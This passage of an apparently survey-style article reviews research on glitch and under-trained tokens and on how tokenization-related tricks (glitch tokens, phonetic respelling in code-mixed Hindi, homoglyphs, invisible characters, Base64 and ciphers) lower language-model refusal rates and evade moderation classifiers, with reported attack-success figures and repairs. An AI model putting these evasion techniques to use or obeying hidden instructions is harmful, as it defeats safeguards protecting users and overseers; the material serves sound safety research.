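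Rumbelow and Watkins also saw answers vary at temperature 0, where the model should always pick its most probable token. A reader pointed out that this happened with ordinary prompts too, because OpenAI's system computed probabilities with small errors. An unreadable token may leave several answers almost equally probable, so that a small error changes which one the model picks.

Readers of Rumbelow and Watkins's post reproduced part of the behavior and worked out where the strings came from. One reader confirmed the substituted words and the answers that broke off early, but not the insults. When this reader asked ChatGPT to repeat a question containing an affected token, it left the token out. Other readers recognized several of the strings as usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands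 of comments containing only a number. The likely explanation is that their names appeared often enough in the tokenizer's data to become tokens, and that a later filter removed the comments from the model's training data.

Land and Bartolo's results fit this account. They confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data, but not in GPT-2 itself.

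By 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins had noted that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though an older model still malfunctioned. The underlying problem has persisted. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Broken characters and advertising slogans

Byte-level tokenizers create another kind of under-trained token. BPE may merge some of a multi-byte character's bytes before it merges the rest. The vocabulary then keeps a token that holds part of a character, or one whole character and part of the next. Once later merges combine this fragment into longer tokens, it may almost never appear in encoded text. Some single-byte tokens can't appear at all, because UTF-8 uses only 243 of the 256 possible bytes.

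These fragments are hard to study because no readable string corresponds to half a character. Land and Bartolo could not ask a model to repeat one, so they left such tokens out of their counts. A model that generates a fragment without its other half produces bytes that don't decode to text. Omitting a byte from the vocabulary also causes errors. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks a byte that UTF-8 uses, and the model receives an end-of-text marker wherever that byte appears in a text.

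Polluted web data produces much longer tokens. Land and Bartolo found tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o that apparently came from Chinese advertisements, including a slogan for a lottery app. Chinese writing has no spaces to stop BPE from merging, so a whole phrase can become one token if scraped pages repeat it often enough. Google's Gemma has under-trained tokens for "stock photos" in several languages.

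### Finding the tokens

Land and Bartolo look for the traces that training leaves in the weights. If a model has separate tables, they rank its tokens by the length of their input rows, with the shortest the most suspicious. If it has a shared table, they start from a set R of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as numbered placeholders, and average their output rows:

u = (1/|R|) Σ Eᵢ, summed over every i in R.

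They then calculate how far each token's row Eᵢ points away from that average:

dᵢ = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

A distance of 0 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means they are at right angles, so tokens with low values are suspicious. Finally, the researchers take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and give the model repetitive prompts that would lead it to reproduce almost any normal token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

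OLMo's developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in training, and the indicators tracked these counts closely for both common and rare tokens. When Land and Bartolo tested the whole vocabulary, 191 tokens failed, and 175 of them were in the top 2%. Across models, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

Li and colleagues instead identified glitch tokens by testing models' behavior. They asked seven models to repeat, spell and give the length of tokens from three vocabularies totaling 182,517 entries, and collected 7,895 tokens on which a model failed at least one task. Many of these lay close together in the embedding space, as expected if training had barely changed their embeddings. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links tokens to their nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters, and concentrates its tests on clusters that contain failures.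 It found 63% of the glitch tokens on average and needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token.

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) recorded attention weights and feed-forward activations while a model tried to repeat a tenth of the tokens in its vocabulary. They compressed each record to 75 numbers, trained a classifier to separate failures from successes, and applied it to the remaining tokens. The search took 89 minutes on average, against 473 for GlitchHunter, and found 64% of glitch tokens. The method produced no false detections, but only because it retested every suspected token with the same task that defined a glitch. In Llama 2, the activations for glitch and normal tokens differed most in the later layers.

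GlitchMiner, which Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, presented at the AAAI conference, searches for tokens that make the model uncertain. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities after a request to repeat token t,

H(t) = −Σ p(v | t) log p(v | t), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. GlitchMiner uses gradients to estimate entropy for tokens with similar embeddings, so it can move towards tokens that make the model more uncertain without running the model on all of them. After 2,000 candidates, it had found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's indicators and 83 for GlitchHunter. Land and Bartolo's indicators were still slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B, and they need only the model's weights to rank tokens.

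These studies don't all count the same thing. In Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens. In the chat version, Wu and colleagues found 532 tokens that failed three different repetition prompts, and Zhang and colleagues found 6,425, a fifth of the vocabulary, that failed a single prompt. Most of that fifth can't be tokens the model hardly ever saw. The failures Li and colleagues collected include "doesn", the start of "doesn't", which one model could not spell. The two Llama 2 models Li and colleagues tested also shared only a third of their glitch tokens, despite having the same tokenizer and training data. Many of the failures must therefore reflect how well a model spells, counts or follows the prompt, so "glitch token" is a much broader term in these papers than "under-trained token".

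### Repairing a model without changing it

A developer who finds such tokens after training could remove the merge rules that create them. Tang and colleagues tried this, and it made matters worse overall. Qwen3.8-27B handled "rastructure" badly, but BPE also builds "Infrastructure" from that piece, so deleting the rule broke a token that had worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the deletions repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but damaged 10% of the normal ones, and the share of the vocabulary that failed rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

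GlitchPatch instead lets the tokenizer finish and then replaces only the ID of the faulty token with IDs of normal tokens that spell the same bytes. This is retokenization limited to one token, and it relies on the model's ability to read non-canonical pieces. To choose a replacement, the method gives the model 12 prompts about the string. It scores each candidate by

U = F/12 − 2R/m₊ − 0.02d/8,

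where F is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, R the number of successful prompts that now fail, m₊ the number that succeeded originally, and d the depth, which may not exceed 8. Suppose the original token passed six prompts, and a replacement with a depth of 2 repairs five others but breaks one. Its score is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005, or about 0.08, just above the required 0.05. Before GlitchPatch stores a replacement, the candidate must also pass separate tests that play no part in the score.

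GlitchPatch repaired 80.5% to 91.0% of the glitch tokens in ten models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, GLM and DeepSeek families, averaging 85.1%. The average share of the vocabulary that failed at least one of the three tasks fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. No normal token got worse in this test, because the method never changes a normal token's ID. Building the replacement table took 22 minutes to about two hours on eight GPUs, and the replacements added less than 0.1% to the average response time.

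How well the repair works depends on which pieces replace the glitch token. In three models, spelling glitch tokens in characters or bytes repaired only about half of them, even with no limit on depth. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens had no usable alternative spelling, mostly because they were already single bytes or other short units. The developer also has to rebuild the table after any fine-tuning.

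The repair helps in practical tasks as well as in the tests that define a glitch. Five models answered questions about named things, copied sentences and completed code, all with a glitch token in the input, and the repair raised their average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%.

### Do these tokens weaken refusal?

An under-trained token is a poor way to hide a harmful word, because a model that can't interpret the token also loses the word's meaning. If these tokens weaken refusal, they probably do so by disrupting how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

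Researchers have thoroughly documented the garbled and unrelated output that glitch tokens can cause. When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token in Li and colleagues' tests, it produced random characters in 72% of cases and repeated the question or asked about it in another 24%. Responses to glitch tokens were more than three times as long as those to normal tokens.

There is much less evidence on refusal than the literature implies. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens could help people get around guardrails, and Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in an early version of *GlitchMiner*, write that glitch tokens can sometimes bypass content filters. Both papers cite the same earlier paper for these claims, and their own experiments measured only detection and repetition. Li and colleagues list toxic output among their findings but give only one example, in which a string of punctuation led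 a GPT-3 model to insult the user. Even the glitch test in garak, a security scanner for language models, checks only whether a model fails to repeat a word.

The direct tests come from one research group. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that glitch tokens bypassed safety mechanisms, with an average unsafe rate of 96.36% across the models they evaluated. GlitchEdit, which mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours, reduced the rate to 2.87%. They disclosed the results to nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

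In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of Mistral-7B, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. They compared their method with GlitchEdit, GlitchProber's activation-adjusting repair, and GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component to the model.

| Repair | Glitch tokens repaired | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.4% |
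| GlitchProber | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 59.5% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73.3% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | 86.7% | 6.1% |

(All figures are averages over the three models.)

GlitchPatch leaves the text of the request unchanged, so the fall from 23.4% to 6.1% is evidence that the encoding of the glitch token affects refusal. But we can't attribute all of the original 23.4% to glitch tokens, because the experiment did not include the same requests without them, and some requests might have drawn unsafe answers anyway. Non-canonical tokens made the models safer in this experiment but less safe in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

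In the table, better repair also doesn't always mean fewer unsafe answers: GlitchCleaner repaired more tokens than GlitchEdit but left nearly twice as many unsafe answers. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behavior directly, so part of its effect may have little to do with making the token readable. The tokens were also drawn at random from the broad category, which covered 12% to 20% of each model's vocabulary and included tokens that a model could repeat and spell but whose characters it miscounted. The result is therefore weak evidence about under-trained tokens in particular.

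The gap between 96.36% and 23.4% is hard to explain, since the second experiment followed the method of the first. The choice of tokens may account for some of it, because a random sample would include many tokens that have little effect. Tang and colleagues also report that the effect carried over between models with different tokenizers. A string that is one token in one vocabulary may be split into several common tokens in another, and an untrained embedding could not explain the effect in that case. The odd text itself might be enough to disturb the model.

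To separate these explanations, a study could also test each harmful request without the extra string and with a rare word that the model processes correctly. Classifiers need a separate test because a string that the policy model processes easily could be an under-trained token for the guard. That would create a gap in monitoring even if the policy model had no glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues report that the risks extend to moderation systems, but their 96.36% figure covers only language models, and none of the other studies tested a guard classifier.

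## Misspelled, disguised and encoded text

When a model answers a misspelled request that it would otherwise refuse, the unfamiliar tokens may have weakened the refusal, as they do in retokenized prompts. The safety training may also have included too little misspelled text, which could cause the same failure with any tokenizer. A developer who confuses these causes could replace the tokenizer when the model only needed different training data.

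People already change the spelling of words to get past filters. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes users of the game platform who retyped blocked words with phonetic spellings, extra letters or different spacing.

### How a spelling error changes the tokens

The toy tokenizer with the merges "ug", "un" and "hug" encodes "hugs" as [hug, s]. Some ordinary typing errors remove the "hug" token and others don't. Doubling the g gives "huggs", which becomes [hug, g, s] and keeps the token. Swapping the u and the g gives "hgus", which becomes [h, g, u, s] because none of the merges applies.

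To measure how much the tokenizer matters, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data sources and initialization but different tokenizers. Native speakers then altered simple multiple-choice questions in five languages. If A is a model's accuracy on the original questions and A′ its accuracy on the altered ones, the relative loss is

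(A − A′) / A.

The models lost an average of 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in the other languages when the text contained noise such as typing errors, scanning errors and stray spaces. Across all kinds of alteration, the average loss ranged from 17% to 27% depending on the tokenizer. The tokenizer with the smallest loss limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. Model size mattered less. Versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and the same tokenizer lost 26%, 26% and 22%.

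A typing error can't break up familiar tokens in the model that read single bytes, because it has no tokens longer than a byte. That model lost only 4% on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11%, but it lost 14% on English noise, almost as much as the average model. Fragmentation therefore explains part of the damage from altered text, and some of the rest would occur with any tokenizer. The experiment tested pretrained models on factual questions, so it didn't directly measure refusal.

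### Phonetic spelling in mixed Hindi and English

In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025, revised April 2026), Aswal and Jaiswal identify tokenization as the root cause of a safety failure. They reworded each of 460 harmful requests as a hypothetical scenario in English, then mixed in Hindi written in Latin letters, a common online style called code-mixing. Finally, they respelled sensitive words by sound, as some people do when they write "dezain" for "design".

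GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it addressed the original request. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators, although it was also one of the four models tested. The table gives attack success rates without added jailbreak instructions. Relevance is the share of non-refusal answers that addressed the request.

| Model | English | Code-mixed | Code-mixed and respelled | Relevance when respelled |
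|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama clearly understood the respelled prompts, yet gave harmful answers to about half or more of them. Aswal and Jaiswal argue that respelling breaks sensitive words into harmless-looking pieces that don't trigger a refusal. They examined this in Llama with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributes to an output, here a refusal. Sensitive words in normal spelling contributed strongly, in some cases up to the middle layers, while the pieces of respelled words contributed little.

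The analysis used only prompts for which code-mixing had mostly failed and respelling had mostly succeeded. It therefore shows what can happen when respelling works, but not how often fragmentation is responsible for the success. In the published example, the respelled version also replaces one sensitive English word with a Hindi word, so its tokens differ partly because the language changed.

### Where Llama stops treating the prompts alike

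Aswal and Jaiswal also trained probes at each layer of Llama-3-8B to separate harmful from harmless English prompts, then applied them unchanged to code-mixed, respelled prompts. On English, the probes were about 99% accurate at every layer. On the altered prompts, their accuracy was at chance (about 50%) at the embedding layer, rose to about 99% at layers 7 to 17, and fell back to chance at layers 24 to 32.

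This pattern doesn't fit the simplest tokenizer explanation, that fragmentation erases the signs of harm, because the probes should then have failed in the middle layers too. The early layers apparently recover the meaning from the pieces, much as they do in Yang and colleagues' experiments on split words, and the difference that affects refusal arises later.

The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the probes could have separated them by subject or style rather than by harmfulness. As in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the information may also have moved to another direction instead of disappearing.

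Aswal and Jaiswal then froze the layers up to 17 and retrained the rest on pairs of prompts, one in English and the other its altered version. The training minimized the sum of two quantities:

L₁ = the average over the retrained layers of 1 − cos(h, h′)

L₂ = τ² KL(p ‖ p′), with τ = 2.

h and h′ are the average activations for the English and altered prompts, and p and p′ are the model's next-token probabilities after each, smoothed by the temperature τ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much p′ differs from p. Because p came from the original model and stayed fixed, the model learned to respond to the altered prompt as it already responded to the English one. This is a form of consistency training, and it needs no examples labelled as refusals.

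They tested the result on 521 new prompts that a fine-tuned model had altered automatically.

| What the training matched | Attack success | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Activations only | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Outputs only | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.91 |

The improvement came from matching the outputs. Matching only the activations restored the probes' accuracy but barely reduced harmful answers, and most of the remaining answers no longer addressed the request. Probes can therefore be accurate on the later layers even when the model fails to refuse.

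The retraining is a promising fix because it more than halved attack success without changing the tokenizer. However, it doesn't identify the cause. The training pairs differed in language as well as spelling, so the retraining would also have helped if the mixture of languages had been the main problem. The relevance score also excludes refusals, so it wouldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless prompts written in this style.

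### Separating spelling from language and framing

Code-mixing alone, with sensitive words spelled normally, raised attack success in all four models. Respelling those words added another 25 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and 28 in Llama. In Gemma and Mistral it lowered attack success, probably in part because those models understood the respelled prompts less well. Respelling lowered Gemma's relevance score from 0.89 to 0.65 and Mistral's from 0.94 to 0.74. The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation if code-mixing alone has an effect of similar size in the two models where respelling raised attack success.

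Aswal and Jaiswal also found that hypothetical framing raised attack success by 11 to 16 points in every model, in a separate comparison using prompts that switched among many languages. This framing can't explain the differences between the columns of the main table, because the English prompts were hypothetical too, but it may have made the models easier to mislead by other means. Their tests on image generators used direct requests instead. Averaged over the five categories of request, attack success for Google's Nano Banana Pro, based on Gemini 3 Pro, was about 0.43 in English, 0.51 with code-mixing and 0.67 with respelling added. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it fell from about 0.32 in English to 0.26.

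OpenAI's moderation service, a guard classifier that reads text, flagged about 61% of the harmful English prompts but only 7.39% (34 of 460) of the code-mixed, respelled versions. This is a large gap in coverage, but as in the main experiment, the drop could come from the Hindi, the spelling or both, because Aswal and Jaiswal give no figure for code-mixed prompts in normal spelling.

They also tested whether a filter could use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Measured with GPT-2, the altered harmful prompts had an average perplexity of 420 and the altered harmless ones 440, compared with 23 and 26 for the English versions. Such a filter could easily detect the writing style, but it would block harmless messages in that style along with harmful ones.

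Older tests on English alone suggest a smaller effect. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave 32 harmful prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. GPT-4 answered one in normal spelling, three with some letters replaced by similar-looking digits and symbols, and five with the vowels removed. Claude answered two with the vowels removed and none in the other two forms. These figures can't be compared directly with Aswal and Jaiswal's because the prompts were so few and the models so different, but they give little reason to think that altered spelling alone would produce a rate of 50% or more.

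A controlled test would keep the request, language, wording and framing the same and compare three versions of the prompt: one spelled correctly, one spelled correctly but split into about as many tokens as the misspelling produces, and one misspelled. If the extra splitting weakened refusal as much as misspelling did, the token boundaries would be enough to explain the effect. If only the misspelling weakened it, the unfamiliar text would be the more likely cause. A second check would be to run the same prompts on safety-trained models that differ only in their tokenizers, including one that reads bytes.

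The experiment would also need to test whether the model understood each version, and to include harmless prompts with the same changes. Misspelling unimportant words in the harmful prompts would show whether the effect depends on misspelling the sensitive words, as the tokenizer explanation predicts. Aswal and Jaiswal's study can't separate these possibilities because it has no English-only respelled prompts. Their results support the narrower conclusion that respelling can add to a safety failure that other changes have already started.

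### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, contains many homoglyphs, which are letters that look the same but have different numbers. The Latin and Cyrillic forms of "a" are one such pair. A word with a Cyrillic "a" looks correctly spelled to a person, but a byte-level tokenizer splits it differently. UTF-8 stores the Latin letter as one byte and the Cyrillic letter as two, so merges that involve the Latin letter no longer apply.

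Unicode also has styled alphabets, such as the bold letters meant for mathematics. In Altıntaş and colleagues' tests, styled characters reduced the models' accuracy more than any other change, by an average of 53%. One model's accuracy fell by only 11% because its tokenizer first converts styled letters to ordinary ones. However, *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) points out that this standard conversion leaves many homoglyphs unchanged.

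Homoglyphs can defeat a classifier that relies on familiar tokens. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that replacing a fifth of the characters with homoglyphs reduced the detection rate of a classifier for AI-written text from 100% to 59%. That was not a safety classifier, and refusal rates can rise instead of falling.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four models on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, both in normal text and with homoglyphs. As in common attack benchmarks, they put the disguised prompts in a template that labeled the text as encoded. All four models could read most of the disguised text. The harm gap is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, so a model that refuses everything has a gap of zero.

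| Model | Normal text: harmful refused | Normal text: harmless refused | Homoglyphs: harmful refused | Homoglyphs: harmless refused | Harm gap, normal to homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.81 to 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.79 to 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.28 |

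All four models refused harmful prompts at rates between 0.91 and 0.99, so they would all look safe on a benchmark that contained only harmful prompts. Their responses to harmless prompts show that Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while Qwen still did so fairly well.

Zhang and colleagues also put normal text inside the same template, which separates the template's effect from that of the disguised characters. The template alone raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0.10 to 0.83, so it accounted for most of the model's lost ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Qwen, the template barely changed the rate (0.11 to 0.12), but adding homoglyphs raised it to 0.33.

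Bold mathematical letters had a different effect. Llama refused 59% of harmful prompts written in them, and Tülu only 44%. This comes closer to a blind spot, because both models could read the letters perfectly but refused far less often than they did in normal text. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how many of the answers were harmful, because their automatic judge of attack success also flagged 61% to 70% of the replies to harmless prompts in normal text. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters and refused everything.

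Later stages of training improved the response to homoglyphs, but it remained worse than the response to normal text. Tülu's developers published the model at three successive stages of fine-tuning. Between the first and the last, its harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on normal text and from 0.20 to 0.46 on homoglyphs. Training that reduced needless refusals on normal text therefore also helped on homoglyphs, but the difference between the two harm gaps stayed at about 0.35.

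Some Unicode characters are invisible, so a message can contain instructions that a human reader can't see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) measured how often models with tool access followed such instructions. The rate was 47.4% for Anthropic's Sonnet model, 30.1% for its Opus model, 10.3% for GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini. Tools made a large difference because a model can write a short program to decode characters it might otherwise ignore. The study treats results from prompts that hinted at the hidden text as a measure of decoding ability, and results from prompts without a hint as a measure of how readily models follow such instructions on their own.

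### Base64 and mismatched generalization

Whole-text encodings leave none of the original words in place. Base64, a standard way to write computer data as ordinary characters, encodes the bytes of a text in groups of three, so the same word can look different depending on its position. The model has to decode the text, because it can't recover the words by joining neighbouring pieces as it can with a misspelling. *Broken-Token* (2025) found that Base64 and several simpler disguises differ so sharply from normal text in characters per token that this ratio alone can help detect them.

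Wei and colleagues introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. Their main example was Base64. Pretraining uses much more text than safety training, and the text is more varied. They proposed that large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining but see few or no encoded requests paired with refusals. This was a hypothesis, because they couldn't inspect the models' training data.

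When the request and the answer were both in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the 32 harmful prompts and Claude v1.3 answered 38%, compared with 3% and 0% in plain text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only 3% in Base64, and another 91% of its replies were unclear, because it generally couldn't decode the requests.

When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% of the prompts and Claude none, so most of the effect came from combining encoded input with encoded output. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model that has begun writing in Base64 is less likely to switch to a refusal. The lack of encoded requests in safety training may therefore be only part of the explanation.

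Mismatched generalization predicts that an encoding becomes dangerous when a model learns to read it. GPT-4 and Claude both handled a simple letter-substitution cipher poorly in 2023, when 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's were unclear. Wei and colleagues expected later models to do better and argued that safety measures would have to become as capable as the models they protect. For example, a guard classifier that can't decode Base64 can't recognize a harmful request written in it.

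The tokenizer matters less here than in the previous cases. It determines how the encoded text is split, and some splits may be easier to decode than others. But a model that read bytes directly would still have to decode Base64 and could still lack safety training on encoded requests.

### Measurements on current models

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models on 440 harmful requests rewritten in 20 styles from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for refusals. Six of the styles change how the request is written, for example with misspellings, slang or dialect, and four use ciphers or codes such as Morse. The table shows the percentage of requests that the models fulfilled, with a small open model for comparison.

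| Model | Plain text | Six writing styles, average | Four ciphers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 1.4 |

(The benchmark's own judge produced these figures. A stricter judge found unsafe answers to only 3.4% to 5.5% of the plain requests for the three commercial models.)

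Changes in writing style made little difference to the commercial models. Latif and colleagues don't give a separate figure for misspellings, but GPT-5.5 fulfilled 26.1% of requests written in slang, its worst style, so its rate for misspelled requests was no higher. Persuasive wording had a much larger effect on the Claude models, raising their averages to between 45% and 48%. Ordinary English misspellings therefore seem to be a minor weakness in these models, although they may still respond differently to respelling in mixed languages, as Nano Banana Pro did.

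The cipher results can't show that the models refused, even though they look like a large improvement on 2023. The benchmark decodes every reply as if it were in the same cipher as the request, then judges the result. If a model understood a harmful request and answered in plain English, the decoder would turn the answer into nonsense and the judge would record no harm. A model that couldn't read the cipher would also score low, which probably explains the 1.4% for the small Qwen model. Latif and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect a failure to decode.

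The gap has probably narrowed for altered English spelling in commercial models, but the evidence for encoded text is inconclusive. A better test would judge each reply both as written and after decoding, check separately that the model can read the cipher, and include harmless requests in the same form. The four ciphers also don't include Base64, the encoding with the clearest results in 2023. Zhang and colleagues tried it on their four open models, but none could read it.

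## Refusal across languages and scripts

Many tokenizers split Amharic and Telugu words into single characters or even single bytes, even when the text is written correctly and nobody has altered it. Models also refuse harmful requests less often in many languages that are split this way. Fragmentation might explain the lower refusal rate, but the languages that tokenizers split most finely also tend to have the least training data, including safety data, which could explain it too.

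### Why some languages need more tokens

If a developer builds a BPE tokenizer on mostly English text, English words and endings take up most of the vocabulary. Hindi, Telugu and Amharic text also starts out as more bytes per character, because UTF-8 stores each character in three bytes and an English letter in one. The word "name" takes four bytes, while Hindi नाम takes nine and Telugu పేరు takes twelve. Joining nine bytes into one token takes eight steps, and each step needs a merge that was frequent enough to enter the vocabulary.

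The fragmentation rate F, in tokens per word, shows the result. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages, under an older tokenizer and the one introduced with GPT-4o. Counting everything between two spaces as a word gives these rates for three of the languages:

| Language | Words | Tokens, older | F, older | Tokens, newer | F, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
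| English | 17 | 27 | 1.6 | 24 | 1.4 |
| Hindi | 17 | 90 | 5.3 | 31 | 1.8 |
| Telugu | 14 | 159 | 11.4 | 45 | 3.2 |

The English and Hindi versions have the same number of words, but the older tokenizer used more than three times as many tokens for the Hindi. It used 159 tokens for the Telugu version, which has fewer than 100 characters, so it often split a single character. The newer tokenizer closed most of the gap. Part of the remaining gap for Telugu comes from grammar, since Telugu often uses one word where English uses several. The number of tokens per word is therefore better for comparing tokenizers on one language than for comparing languages.

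Larger samples show the same pattern. In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss used 1.3 tokens per English word, while GPT-2's used 7.5 per Hindi word. Recent tokenizers still differ widely. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports 11.9 tokens per Amharic word for Llama 3.1, 6.5 for Qwen 3 and 3.0 for Gemma 4. Two other tokenizers, one from OpenAI and one from Mistral, also used 11.9, probably because all three encode the Ethiopic script almost byte by byte. In Odia, a language of eastern India, Llama 3.1 uses 16.8 tokens per word, while *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), one of several designs meant to treat languages more equally, uses 4.1.

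Latin script doesn't guarantee a low fragmentation rate. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found rates of 2.7 to 3.0 across three models for Nepali written in Latin letters. Gemma's tokenizer split the words least, but the model scored worst of the three after fine-tuning. Because the rates were so close, this is only weak evidence against using fragmentation to measure how well a model handles a language.

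### Retokenization in 27 languages

Most tests of retokenization have used English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, by Ghosh and Jyothi, extends them to 27 languages and six benchmarks of reading, reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. The models received each prompt as canonical tokens, as random segmentations (with results averaged over five draws) and as individual characters. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model lost.

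| Model | Random segmentation | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Longer token sequences don't fully explain the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one benchmark with non-canonical segmentations that had almost the same number of tokens as the canonical ones. Accuracy still fell from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic and from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi, though it hardly changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%). On a reading benchmark, the loss was somewhat smaller in the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters (10.8%) than in the one with 4 billion (14.6%).

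Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that retokenization does more harm in languages whose words are split into more tokens, but their evidence is weak. For each language, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a model answers a retokenized question correctly, using its success on the canonical version and the question's fragmentation rate. In English, the coefficient for fragmentation was −1.11, so one extra token per word cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a third (e⁻¹·¹¹ = 0.33). The coefficient was −0.97 in Chinese but only −0.15 in Italian and −0.14 in Basque. Each regression compares questions within one language, so it can't show that fragmentation explains differences between languages. In a separate test, which used the models' activations to match sentences with their translations, accuracy fell most in European languages with plenty of training data.

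Qwen's tokenizer already splits Bengali, Telugu, Gujarati and six other languages almost into characters, so Ghosh and Jyothi left them out of the main comparison. An average Gujarati test sentence has only about 13 valid tokenizations under Qwen's vocabulary, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's. On science questions in Gujarati, random retokenization lowered Qwen's score by 1.7 percentage points and Gemma's by 4.2. Extreme fragmentation leaves almost nothing to retokenize, so if it weakens refusal in these languages, it must do so through the canonical tokens.

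As a remedy, Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training set contained 1,116 English science questions, each repeated in up to 30 copies with different segmentations. The table shows average accuracy on the test questions in all the languages.

| Training | Canonical | Random | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
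| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 copies, varied segmentation | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

The improvement carried over from English to the other languages, which is useful where training data is scarce. But repeating the questions in canonical tokens produced most of the improvement, and the relative loss under random segmentation stayed about the same (8.5% before training and 8.6% after). The training made the model better at the task without making it much less sensitive to token boundaries. The experiment didn't test refusals.

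### The refusal gap

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusal of the same requests in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. The low-resource group contains Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The test set for each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, translated from English with Google Translate.

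| Model | Harmful refused, high | Harmful refused, medium | Harmful refused, low | Harmless refused, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
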